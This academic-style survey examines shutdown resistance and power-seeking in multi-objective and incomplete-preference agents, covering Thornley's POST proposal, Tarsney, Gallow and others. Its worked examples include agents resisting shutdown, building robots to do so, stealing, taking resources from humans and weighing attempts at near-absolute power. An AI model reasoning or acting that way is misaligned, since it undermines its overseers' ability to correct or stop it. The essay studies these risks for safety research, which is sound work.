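An agent with aspirations doesn't maximize even its safety score. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the agent several metrics and a convex set of acceptable totals, meaning a set with no dents or holes. The agent has to bring its *expected* totals into this set. One of their examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most a euro each. If $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples and $c$ is the cost, the set is

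$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \geq 0;\; c \leq o + a = 10\}.$$

More fruit isn't better, and the agent never combines the three numbers into one.

The difficulty is keeping the promise at every step. In a simple example with one metric and invented numbers, the agent needs an expected total of 4.5. One action lets it reach any expected total from 0 to 4, and another lets it reach any from 5 to 10. Neither range includes 4.5, so the agent tosses a coin to choose an action. It then aims for 4 if it took the first action and 5 if it took the second, which averages to 4.5. At the next state, it repeats the procedure with its new target.

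With several metrics, the reachable totals form complicated shapes, which Dima and colleagues approximate from the inside by simplices, the generalization of triangles to any number of dimensions. Each corner is the expected result of one reference policy, so two metrics need three policies. At each step, the algorithm picks one candidate action freely and others that move the totals in different directions. It shifts and shrinks the acceptable set to fit what each action can achieve. It then chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities that keep the average acceptable and make the freely picked action as likely as possible.

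They prove that this works whenever the initial set overlaps the simplex of the reference policies, and that the time per step grows only polynomially with the number of metrics. They have no such proof for finding the reference policies. In their experiments on random environments, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of metrics, and they conjecture that this holds more widely.

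The proofs assume a finite environment with known probabilities, in which the agent is never in the same state twice. A state where an agent could stay for ten steps therefore has to be represented as ten different states. An average can also be acceptable when the individual results are not. For example, if the acceptable average is ten oranges, an agent can meet it by buying twenty half the time and none otherwise. The paper suggests preferring actions that reduce this variation.

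Giving up maximization doesn't remove the tendency to survive. Like a satisficer, an agent that picks at random among the acceptable outcomes is on average as likely to survive as a maximizer.

Dima and colleagues use the free choice among adequate actions to address safety. They argue that choosing at random is already a precaution, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. They also propose several criteria for choosing, including "disordering potential", which they relate loosely to power-seeking. A state's disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from that state if it tried. In a deterministic environment where different actions lead to different states, it is the logarithm of the number of possible futures.

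This comes close to penalizing the open options that POWER rewards. Suppose one action leads to shutdown and another to a state with three possible futures, and both can meet the aspiration. An agent that picks between them at random shuts down half the time. Dima and colleagues suggest making an action's probability proportional to $e^{-\beta g}$, where $g$ is the action's score on the criterion and $\beta$ sets how much the criterion matters. With $\beta = 1$, shutdown has weight $e^0 = 1$ and the other action has weight $e^{-\ln 3} = 1/3$, so the agent shuts down three-quarters of the time.

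Rearranging the values of the outcomes doesn't affect this preference, because the criterion depends on the shape of the environment. The proof for permuted tables therefore doesn't cover the agent. The paper offers the criterion as a heuristic and doesn't prove that it makes agents safe. It also warns against minimizing the criterion outright, since the aim is to avoid extreme optimization of any measure.

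An agent can use such criteria only to choose among actions that its aspiration allows. Dima and colleagues allow aspirations about the probability of an event, such as at least a 0.99 chance of a year without an accident. In the chemical plant, an agent with that aspiration still has to take control at least eight times in nine, however strongly its other criteria favour leaving the staff in charge.

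## Objectives left uncombined

An agent can also choose without combining its objectives. It rejects an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining options are Pareto-undominated, and the agent has no preference among them. In the earlier Pac-Man table, the ghost is worth $(10,1)$, the cherry $(5,8)$ and the apple $(0,3)$. The agent rejects the apple because the cherry is better on both objectives, and it has no preference between the ghost and the cherry.

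When several options remain, the agent still has to pick one, and whether it tends to avoid shutdown depends on how it picks.

### Preferences with gaps

Economists would say that this agent has incomplete preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the agent is indifferent, a small improvement to either option makes the agent prefer it. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives the example of two envelopes with three dollars in each. If either one gains a dollar, you will want that one. But you might have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, and a small raise for the clown might not change that. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap. Pac-Man has one between the ghost and the cherry, since improving the cherry from $(5,8)$ to $(6,9)$ still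 leaves it worse than the ghost on the first objective.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, connect such gaps to having several objectives. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, except that they may be incomplete. Under a technical condition on the set of prizes, there is then a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that the agent finds lottery $p$ at least as good as lottery $q$ exactly when

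$$\mathbb{E}_p[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_q[u] \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If $\mathcal{U}$ contains one function, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains the two columns of the Pac-Man table, the agent is the one described above. Adding positively weighted sums of the columns to $\mathcal{U}$ doesn't change the agent's preferences, because any such sum ranks two options the same way the columns do when both columns agree. So the agent prefers one option to another only if it would do so under every choice of positive weights.

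Gambles can change which options are undominated. In the earlier example with outcomes $(1,1)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, neither $(3,0)$ nor $(0,3)$ dominates $(1,1)$. But a coin toss between them is worth $(1.5,1.5)$ on average, which dominates $(1,1)$.

### Random picks and defaults

Suppose Pac-Man picks at random among the undominated outcomes. In four of the six ways to arrange the rows of his table, the ghost gets one of the two undominated rows, and he dies half the time. In the other two, he always survives. His average chance of survival is $2/3$, as it is for any permutation-equivariant rule that always picks an outcome. Death is never more likely than survival, so the tendency to survive remains, although the two are equally likely in four of the six arrangements.

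Now suppose Pac-Man keeps a default outcome unless another outcome dominates it, and the default is the ghost, which will catch him unless he moves. He then dies for certain in those four arrangements. Swapping the ghost's row with the cherry's doesn't change this, because the ghost is still the default. The rule isn't permutation-equivariant, so the theorem no longer applies.

This comes from a built-in bias rather than from the number of objectives, as it did with the quantilizer whose base distribution favoured the ghost. But an agent with incomplete preferences needs some way to choose when it has no preference, and keeping the default is a natural one.

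Adding objectives makes the default harder to dislodge. In another illustration made for this text, an agent has four possible outcomes, one of which is shutdown. Each outcome's value on each objective is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Let $M_k(n)$ be the expected number of undominated outcomes among $n$ outcomes with $k$ objectives. Then

$$M_1(n) = 1, \qquad M_k(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{k-1}(i)}{i}.$$

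To see why, rank the outcomes from best to worst on the last objective. Only the $i-1$ outcomes above it can dominate the one in place $i$, and they do so only if one of them beats it on all the other $k-1$ objectives. It is therefore undominated with the same probability as one of $i$ random outcomes with $k-1$ objectives, which is $M_{k-1}(i)/i$. For four outcomes,

$$M_2(4) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 2.08, \qquad M_3(4) = 1 + \tfrac{3/2}{2} + \tfrac{11/6}{3} + \tfrac{25/12}{4} \approx 2.88.$$

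Each of the four outcomes, including shutdown, is equally likely to be undominated, so the probability that shutdown is undominated is the expected number of undominated outcomes divided by four. If shutdown is the default, the probability that the agent keeps it is 0.25 with one objective, 0.52 with two and 0.72 with three.

The same rule protects continued operation if that is the default. Suppose the default is one of the three outcomes in which the agent keeps running. Suppose also that when other outcomes dominate the default, the agent picks at random among those that are themselves undominated. If it leaves the default, it is equally likely to end up in each of the other three outcomes. With two objectives, it keeps the default with probability 0.52, so it shuts down with probability $(1-0.52)/3 \approx 0.16$.

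| Objectives | Shuts down, random pick | Shuts down, shutdown is default | Shuts down, one way of running is default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

A deployed AI system usually keeps running until someone stops it, so continued operation is at least as natural a default as shutdown. Designers who want the rule to favour shutdown must deliberately make shutdown the default.

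The numbers also depend on how many outcomes are available. With a thousand outcomes instead of four, the agent keeps shutdown as its default only 0.1% of the time with one objective, 0.7% with two and 2.9% with three, because another outcome usually dominates it. The figures for two and three objectives would be lower if the agent could gamble between outcomes. But if two objectives are exactly opposed, no outcome dominates another, so the agent always keeps the default.

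### Making the agent neutral about when it shuts down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) uses incomplete preferences without relying on a default, and notes that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. His proposal is about trajectories, which are the possible lives of an agent. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown.

Thornley starts from a problem with complete preferences. Suppose a money-making agent prefers a long trajectory that earns \$2 to an equally long one that earns \$1. If it is indifferent between the \$1 trajectory and some short trajectory, it must prefer the \$2 trajectory to the short one, and then it may have a reason to delay shutdown. Only indifference would prevent this, and the agent can't be indifferent between the short trajectory and both long ones. He develops this into more general theorems in an earlier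 journal article.

Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the main theorem assumes the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. An agent that respects human wishes might care a great deal once someone has asked it to shut down. It might also take the request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. An agent with complete preferences therefore doesn't have to resist shutdown, but this reply relies on the agent having the right preferences, and Thornley wants a safeguard in case we fail to instil them.

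His condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent may have any preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, which he takes to mean that it would choose between them at random. The related condition in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* is that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other.

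One might expect such an agent to toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will last. Every action leaves some chance of each length, so it chooses between lotteries, as in his example of an agent that wants paperclips:

| Action | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips |
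| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$ from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each possible length. At every length, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, so it allows shutdown.

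POST alone doesn't give this result, so Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone with no favourite ice cream flavour wouldn't bribe the shop to rig a wheel that picks the flavour. He then derives what he calls Neutrality, the property that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

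An added example shows why the assumption matters. In it, an agent of the kind that Dubra and colleagues describe has two utility functions. Both count paperclips, but one adds 10 for surviving past step 1 and the other subtracts 10. For the trajectories in the table, this agent satisfies POST. The first function gives $1.8 + 9 = 10.8$ for resisting and $1.2 + 1 = 2.2$ for allowing. The second gives $1.8 - 9 = -7.2$ for resisting and $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$ for allowing. The functions rank the actions in opposite orders, so the agent prefers neither. If it picks at random, it resists half the time, so incomplete preferences alone aren't enough to make it accept shutdown.

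With a few more conditions, Thornley obtains a rule for every choice between lotteries that give some chance to the same lengths. If $u_l(X_l)$ is the expected utility of lottery $X$ given that the length is $l$, the agent picks the lottery with the highest

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l).$$

In the example, allowing shutdown scores $1 + 3 = 4$ and resisting it scores $0 + 2 = 2$. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the sum, so the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

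This score is a single number, and Thornley points out that the agent's preferences are complete over the choices it will face. During training, gaps in the agent's preferences lead it to ignore the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. In use, the agent is a maximizer again. The shutdown result doesn't apply to it because its rule treats short and long trajectories differently, so swapping the values of a short trajectory and a long one doesn't swap its choices.

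The training reward can be scalar too. Thornley gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can only vary the length by choosing at random, and small trained agents have learned to do so. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* suggests that a one-dimensional reward presumably can't produce a gap, but in that paper a gap means that the agent won't give up either option for the other, rather than that it chooses at random.

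### Power-seeking within a given length

The counting argument still works for trajectories of the same length, because swapping their utilities also swaps the agent's choices. Suppose an agent will be shut down after ten steps whatever it does. It can commit to one project, or first acquire a resource that lets it choose among three others. If the four projects have different utilities, the best project is among those three in three-quarters of the ways to assign the utilities. Thornley's agent therefore tends to acquire the resource, as an ordinary maximizer does.

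The agent also protects itself from everything other than shutdown. Thornley defines a trajectory's length by when the agent receives a shutdown signal, so being hit by a car doesn't shorten the trajectory. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic because it would otherwise risk spending its remaining steps disabled. He counts this as an advantage, since a robot that ignored cars would be useless. But an agent would have the same motive to guard its hardware and supplies against rivals.

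Thornley discusses several ways in which the agent could still end up resisting shutdown:

- It might do so by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He recommends having several independent ways to shut it down.
- Surviving an attempt to resist might be evidence that the agent is powerful and can expect to make many paperclips. This can make resisting look better *given* a long life. He expects the agent to spend very little on such attempts, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.
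- It might arrange in advance to resist shutdown only if it receives good news.

An example that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues illustrates the last of these. An agent earns \$1 at each of its first two steps and sees the result of a coin toss at the first. One result guarantees the agent a third step but no more money. The other would bring \$3 more at the third step, but the agent will probably be shut down before reaching it. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would resist shutdown if the second result comes up.

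| | Shutdown early | Runs on, earns \$2 in total | Runs on, earns \$5 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Robot | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Given a long life, the agent expects $(0.5 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 5)/0.6 = 2.50$ dollars without the robot and $(0.5 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 5)/0.9 \approx 3.33$ with it. A short life is worth \$2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if building is free. Thornley shows that a cost of \$1 deters it. But the agent adds its scores for the two lengths and pays the cost in both, so it would still build the robot for less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects the cheapest way to make such an arrangement to be obvious, so people could notice it and shut the agent down. That is plausible in many cases, but it is a prediction about costs that doesn't follow from POST.

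Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn \$1 honestly or steal \$2, and it earns a further \$100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing makes immediate shutdown 99% likely, while working makes it 1% likely. The agent steals because stealing brings in more if it is shut down (\$2 rather than \$1) and more if it isn't (\$102 rather than \$101). On average, the user gets \$3 instead of \$100. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft.

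Thorstad calls such losses a high "safety tax". He compares the reasoning to a tax dodger's argument that, whether or not he goes to jail, he is better off not paying. The dodger forgets that paying affects his chance of going to jail. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by saying that the dodger prefers freedom to jail, whereas the agent Thornley proposes has no preference between a long life and a short one. This defends the agent against the charge that it is irrational, but its user does prefer \$100 to \$3. When staying in operation is valuable, an agent that ignores this will do worse, and the loss has no upper limit.

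### Whether the gaps would last

An agent might have a reason to get rid of its incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that they are choosing a pizza together and will trade the one they have only if both prefer the new one. This is the default-keeping rule again, with the current pizza as the default. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
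|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John blocks a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks one from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could gain by agreeing to stop blocking these trades.

Suppose that half the time David and John have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they refuse both trades, David averages $(1+3)/2 = 2$ and John averages $(2+1)/2 = 1.5$. If they accept both, David averages 2.5 and John averages 2. When the two offers aren't equally common, they can use a lottery to decide who gives way, so that they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of some of the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them in until it maximizes a single utility function. If they are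 right, an agent that stays shut down by default might give up that default through the same kind of bargaining.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents its argument as informal and lists several gaps in it. For example, the argument assumes that the two subagents ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. In a comment on the post, Thornley objects that it considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which any one of the agent's utility functions can veto a trade.

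Agents that choose more freely face a different danger. Suppose you prefer mint chocolate chip ice cream to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either of them. You might trade your mint chocolate chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint. You would end up with something you like less than what you started with, although no single trade went against your preferences.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule that avoids this. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent rules out any that was worse than another at an earlier point. If you once had the mint with chips, you would refuse to swap pistachio for plain mint. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and plans by working backward from the end never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Thornley similarly suggests that agents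 can make a plan and stick to it. He points out that designers only need it to be possible for past options to affect an agent's present choices, even if some philosophers consider this irrational.

The pizza example also raises a worry that Petersen calls trammelling. Planning ahead can lead John and David to accept both trades, just as they would if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their behaviour no longer shows the gaps in their preferences. Petersen answers that we should look at which plans were acceptable at the start. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water and sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. He also proves limits on how far an agent's choices can fill in the gaps when it meets options it had never thought of.

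One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves all of the trammelling to the first step. That could be just as bad for shutdown, because an agent that randomly picks a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then sticks to it, may fight anyone who tries to press it. Petersen's theorems show that incomplete preferences needn't be self-defeating, but they don't show that an agent with such preferences will accept shutdown. Thornley's proposal relies on Neutrality for that.

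Thornley acknowledges that neutrality violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses a preference between them. Dubra and colleagues keep this axiom, so their theorem doesn't apply to his agents. Agents that violate it can also be exploited in known ways, and an agent that noticed this might try to change its preferences so that it would resist shutdown. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult, to use resources and usually to be easy to spot. In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he agrees that the desired behaviour requires incomplete preferences and says he is optimistic that they can be kept incomplete.

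## Whether the conclusion holds for goal-directed agents in general

The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe an agent that collects reward at every step, but many goals depend on a final outcome instead. For example, a politician who wants to win an election cares about the result, not a discounted sum of daily rewards. Christian Tarsney therefore drops the reinforcement-learning setting in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and asks whether agents with such goals would still tend to seek power.

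His agent moves through a finite decision tree. At some branching points the agent chooses the branch, and at others the branch is random, with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy, possibly randomized, produces a lottery over these outcomes, so we can describe any position in the tree by the set of lotteries available from it.

Tarsney models an agent that maximizes expected utility. He puts no limits on which outcomes the agent values, but its utility function still gives each outcome a single number. He calls expected-utility maximization a substantive assumption and adopts it because it is standard. He is skeptical of the argument, which Omohundro also used, that agents without a utility function are open to exploitation.

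Instead of counting objectives within an orbit, Tarsney draws the utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it.
- It is regular, so every region of possible utility functions has some probability, however small.
- The agent almost surely values at least two outcomes differently.

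Under Symmetry, all rearrangements are equally likely, so the condition raises the same doubt about real designers as Turner's count does. Tarsney intends these conditions to represent ignorance about an agent's goals and doesn't claim that the goals of future AI systems will be random.

He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of positions. Suppose a random agent has to choose between two positions. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

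### Four kinds of power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and compares positions in four ways.

| Kind of power | Position $X$ has more power than $Y$ if | Strength claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | $X$ offers every lottery that $Y$ does, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | The lotteries at $Y$ lie strictly inside the set at $X$ | Absolute |
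| Permuted inclusion | $X$ offers a relabelled copy of the lotteries at $Y$, and others | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the lotteries at $Y$ lies strictly inside the set at $X$ | Strict |

Inclusion works because an extra lottery can't make the agent worse off, and for some utility functions that lottery is better than all the others. Interiority is stronger because the agent can always improve on its best lottery at $Y$ by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

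Neither needs relabelling. Tarsney uses inclusion to argue for survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, and if it had survived, it could have got roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. This assumes that the agent doesn't care about being shut down in itself. If being shut down is one of the outcomes it values, as death by ghost was for Pac-Man, doing nothing no longer gives roughly the same lottery, and we need relabelling again.

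The claims about relabelled copies need a small correction, because a random agent is not always equally likely to choose either of two options that are relabellings of each other. In an example added here, one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities $1/2$, $1/3$ and $1/6$, and the other gives them with probabilities $1/6$, $1/2$ and $1/3$. Suppose the agent almost certainly values one outcome at about 1 and the other two at about 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the valued one. The first option is better only if the agent values outcome 1, so the agent chooses the second option about two times in three.

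This relabelling moves the three outcomes in a circle, which is a problem for Tarsney's argument for permuted inclusion. The argument works if the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs, as Turner and colleagues require. Permuted interiority needs the same restriction because its proof relies on the result for permuted inclusion.

### When an agent has enough power

Tarsney's results carry over to an agent with several objectives if it combines them into one number for each outcome before averaging, as under ESR. The agent then has an ordinary utility function, so only the conditions on the distribution still need to be checked.

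An agent that averages each objective first, as under SER, can behave differently. In another added example, there are three outcomes and three objectives, and each outcome scores 1 on a different objective and 0 on the others. The agent judges a lottery by its lowest expected score, which is the smallest of the three probabilities. It can choose between two positions:

- One offers every lottery in which each outcome has a probability of at least 0.3.
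- The other offers every possible lottery, which Tarsney calls absolute power.

An agent that values only outcome 1 gets an expected utility of at most 0.4 from the limited position and 1 from absolute power. The agent with three objectives wants each outcome to have a probability of $1/3$, and it can get this from either position, so it is indifferent between them and would refuse absolute power if gaining it had any downside. This remains true if we change the nine scores slightly, because the best lottery still gives each outcome a probability close to $1/3$.

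Tarsney's strongest result, the one about interiority, depends on the agent having a single utility function. Having more lotteries still never hurts the agent in the example, but it may not help either.

### Why no measure of power ranks everything

Some positions have no ranking under any of the four definitions. Tarsney proves that a better definition can't fix this, because no complete ranking of positions is even weakly convergent if all we know about the agent is that its utility function satisfies his conditions.

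With four outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

- In the first, the agent eliminates one outcome and gets each of the others with probability $1/3$.
- In the second, the agent picks one outcome to have probability $1/2$, and each of the others has probability $1/6$.

If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, an agent in the first position can eliminate the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, compared with $5/6$ in the second position. If only one outcome is worth 1, an agent in the second position can boost its probability and get $1/2$, compared with $1/3$ in the first. An agent satisfied by most outcomes therefore wants the power to avoid the worst one, and an agent satisfied by few wants the power to get the best one. A symmetric distribution can put almost all its probability on either kind of agent.

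The way an agent combines its objectives can affect which kind it is. As an added illustration, suppose each of the four outcomes is independently worth 1 or 0 on each objective, with equal chances. The first position is better when exactly three outcomes are good, the second is better when exactly one is, and they tie otherwise. With one objective, those two cases are equally likely, so neither position has an advantage. If the agent has two objectives and values each outcome by the minimum of the two, an outcome is good only if it is good on both, which has a probability of $1/4$. The probability that exactly one outcome is good is then $4 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^3 = 27/64$, and the probability that exactly three are good is $3/64$, so the second position is better nine times as often as the first. If the agent takes the maximum instead, the first position is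 better nine times as often as the second.

The incompleteness matters less if an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery available from any other position, so every expected-utility maximizer likes absolute power at least as much as any other position. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, is almost as attractive.

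The agent may still decide that the attempt isn't worth the risk. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 if it does nothing, 0.9 if it gains near-absolute power and 0 if it tries and fails. It tries if the chance of failure is below $1 - 0.5/0.9 = 4/9$. If it already expects 0.85 from doing nothing, it tries only if the chance of failure is below $1/18$. If success would bring only 0.55 because many other powerful agents remain, an agent that expects 0.5 from doing nothing tries only if the chance of failure is below $1/11$. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may predict little about AI systems in a world where nobody can hope to dominate.

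### Random desires that mostly cancel out

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also models goals as random but reaches a more skeptical conclusion. He gives a superintelligent agent a desire function, which assigns a number to every way the world could be. Each world's number is random and independent of the others, with a distribution that is symmetric around the same mean for every world.

Gallow also lets the agent care about how it achieves an outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of $\pi$ might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to turn humanity into computers. When means matter in this way, two different actions never lead to exactly the same world, so inclusion can't rank them in a single decision.

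Under these assumptions, in any one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing resources. When there are three or more actions, the agent tends to favour those that leave less to chance. This bias can be modest. In Gallow's example with three actions, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

The even split depends on desires that are symmetric around their average, and combining objectives can break this symmetry. In an added example, the agent chooses between a certain outcome and a coin toss between two others. Each outcome has two independent values, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent uses the lower one. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts by which the scores of the two coin-toss outcomes fall short of 1, the probability that the certain outcome is better is

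$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + 2\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}\right) = \frac{17}{36}.$$

The agent therefore prefers the coin toss $19/36$ of the time, slightly more than half. If each outcome had one uniformly drawn value, the split would be exactly even.

Like Turner, Gallow finds a bias toward keeping choices open when decisions have several stages. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes' values come from the same distribution, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent waits nine times in ten.

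But keeping choices open can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of humans would leave an agent with more choices, because other decision-makers tend to create choices.

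Gallow also finds that agents tend to preserve their desires in some decisions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the related claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias toward most of the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources and improving one's own intelligence. He concludes that the biases he does find are at best weak support for the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

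### Resources instead of permutations

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved some of the earliest theorems in this area, and their proofs don't use permutations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes the subject as strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends, but the theorems concern one agent with a given utility function and the resources it can take.

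As Thorstad presents the model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among them and acts in each one, which may produce new resources. It maximizes the sum of its utilities for the regions over a fixed number of steps. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns at least the resources put into it and sometimes more. Roughly, the theorems show the following:

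- If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, adding a feasible cheap lunch there to its best plan leaves the plan just as good.
- If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every best plan extracts resources from the region.
- This remains true if it does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

The agent needs resources for its goals, so it takes them from places it doesn't value. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do if its values were rearranged.

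Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the example of a universe of bits, where the agent values a weighted count of the 1s in each region. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. They conclude that the agent doesn't leave the human region alone, whatever weight it gives that region. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it.

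A small version of the setup, made for this report, shows what would change if the agent had several objectives. The human region starts with ten 1s and another region starts with ten 0s, and only the final state counts. If the agent scrambles $k$ bits in the human region and uses the energy elsewhere, it ends with $k$ 1s in the other region and $10-k$ in the human region.

| How the agent chooses | Bits taken from humans |
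|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with more weight on the other region | 10 |
| Minimum of the two counts | 5 |
| Other region first, but at least nine 1s left for humans | 1 |
| Two objectives, both better with more 1s in the other region | 10 |

In the last row, taking everything is better on both objectives, so an agent following any rule that rejects dominated options still takes everything. A second objective protects the human region only if it concerns that region, and even then the agent may take half of it.

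### What Thorstad's objection establishes

Thorstad uses his bank-robbery example to argue that Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization, because agents have several goals and don't always sacrifice the others for one of them. Gallow draws a similar distinction when he says that being a billionaire would help him but that he is unlikely to spend the time needed to become one. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

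Thorstad raises three objections to the Turner model:

- Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown and only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Avoiding shutdown might help an agent that wants to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that many agents want to.
- The threat may be easy to remove. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same counting argument then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If we reply that a clever agent would value all of these states alike, we have given up the assumption that made the count work.
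- Rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us what the agent will do, because the agent acts on the values it has.

The Dreamland objection works against counts over individual states. It is weaker if rewards depend on features, because a thousand dream states with the same features then always have the same reward. But this reply requires knowing which features matter, so it supports Thorstad's view that the power-seeking argument needs more substantive assumptions.

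To illustrate the third objection, Thorstad gives an agent in Turner's eight-state environment a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for $A_1$ and $A_2$, 1 for $B_1$ and $B_2$, and 0 elsewhere. The agent shuts itself down, although it would do something else under most rearrangements of these rewards. By a count made for this report, shutdown is strictly best for an average-reward maximizer in 321 (19%) of the 1,680 distinct arrangements, of which 210 assign shutdown a reward of 3, 108 a reward of 2, and 3 a reward of 1. Thorstad argues that the existence of the other arrangements doesn't make the agent lucky to have the values it has. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but having many possible crimes to choose from doesn't make him likely to commit one.

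Thorstad credits the theorems with slightly too much. He derives the comparison between shutdown and the two rooms from the result that requires exact timing, but that result doesn't cover the comparison. His objections don't depend on this derivation.

The vector version of the proof still applies to an agent with several goals unless we know something about what those goals are. In Thorstad's case we do, because people commonly have goals that count against robbery.

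This kind of knowledge can outweigh the count. In a simple added model, an agent can cooperate with humans or disempower them in nine different ways. With probability $q$, its goals rule out all nine. Otherwise its values are random, and each of the ten options is equally likely to be best. The probability that it cooperates is

$$q + \frac{1-q}{10}.$$

If $q = 0$, this is 0.1, and if $q = 0.9$, it is 0.91. With a thousand ways to disempower humans instead of nine, the second figure falls only to about 0.90. This supports Thorstad's point about the old lady, since adding bad options hardly matters if the agent's goals probably exclude them all. But in the other 10% of cases, the count still applies, and the agent almost always disempowers humans.

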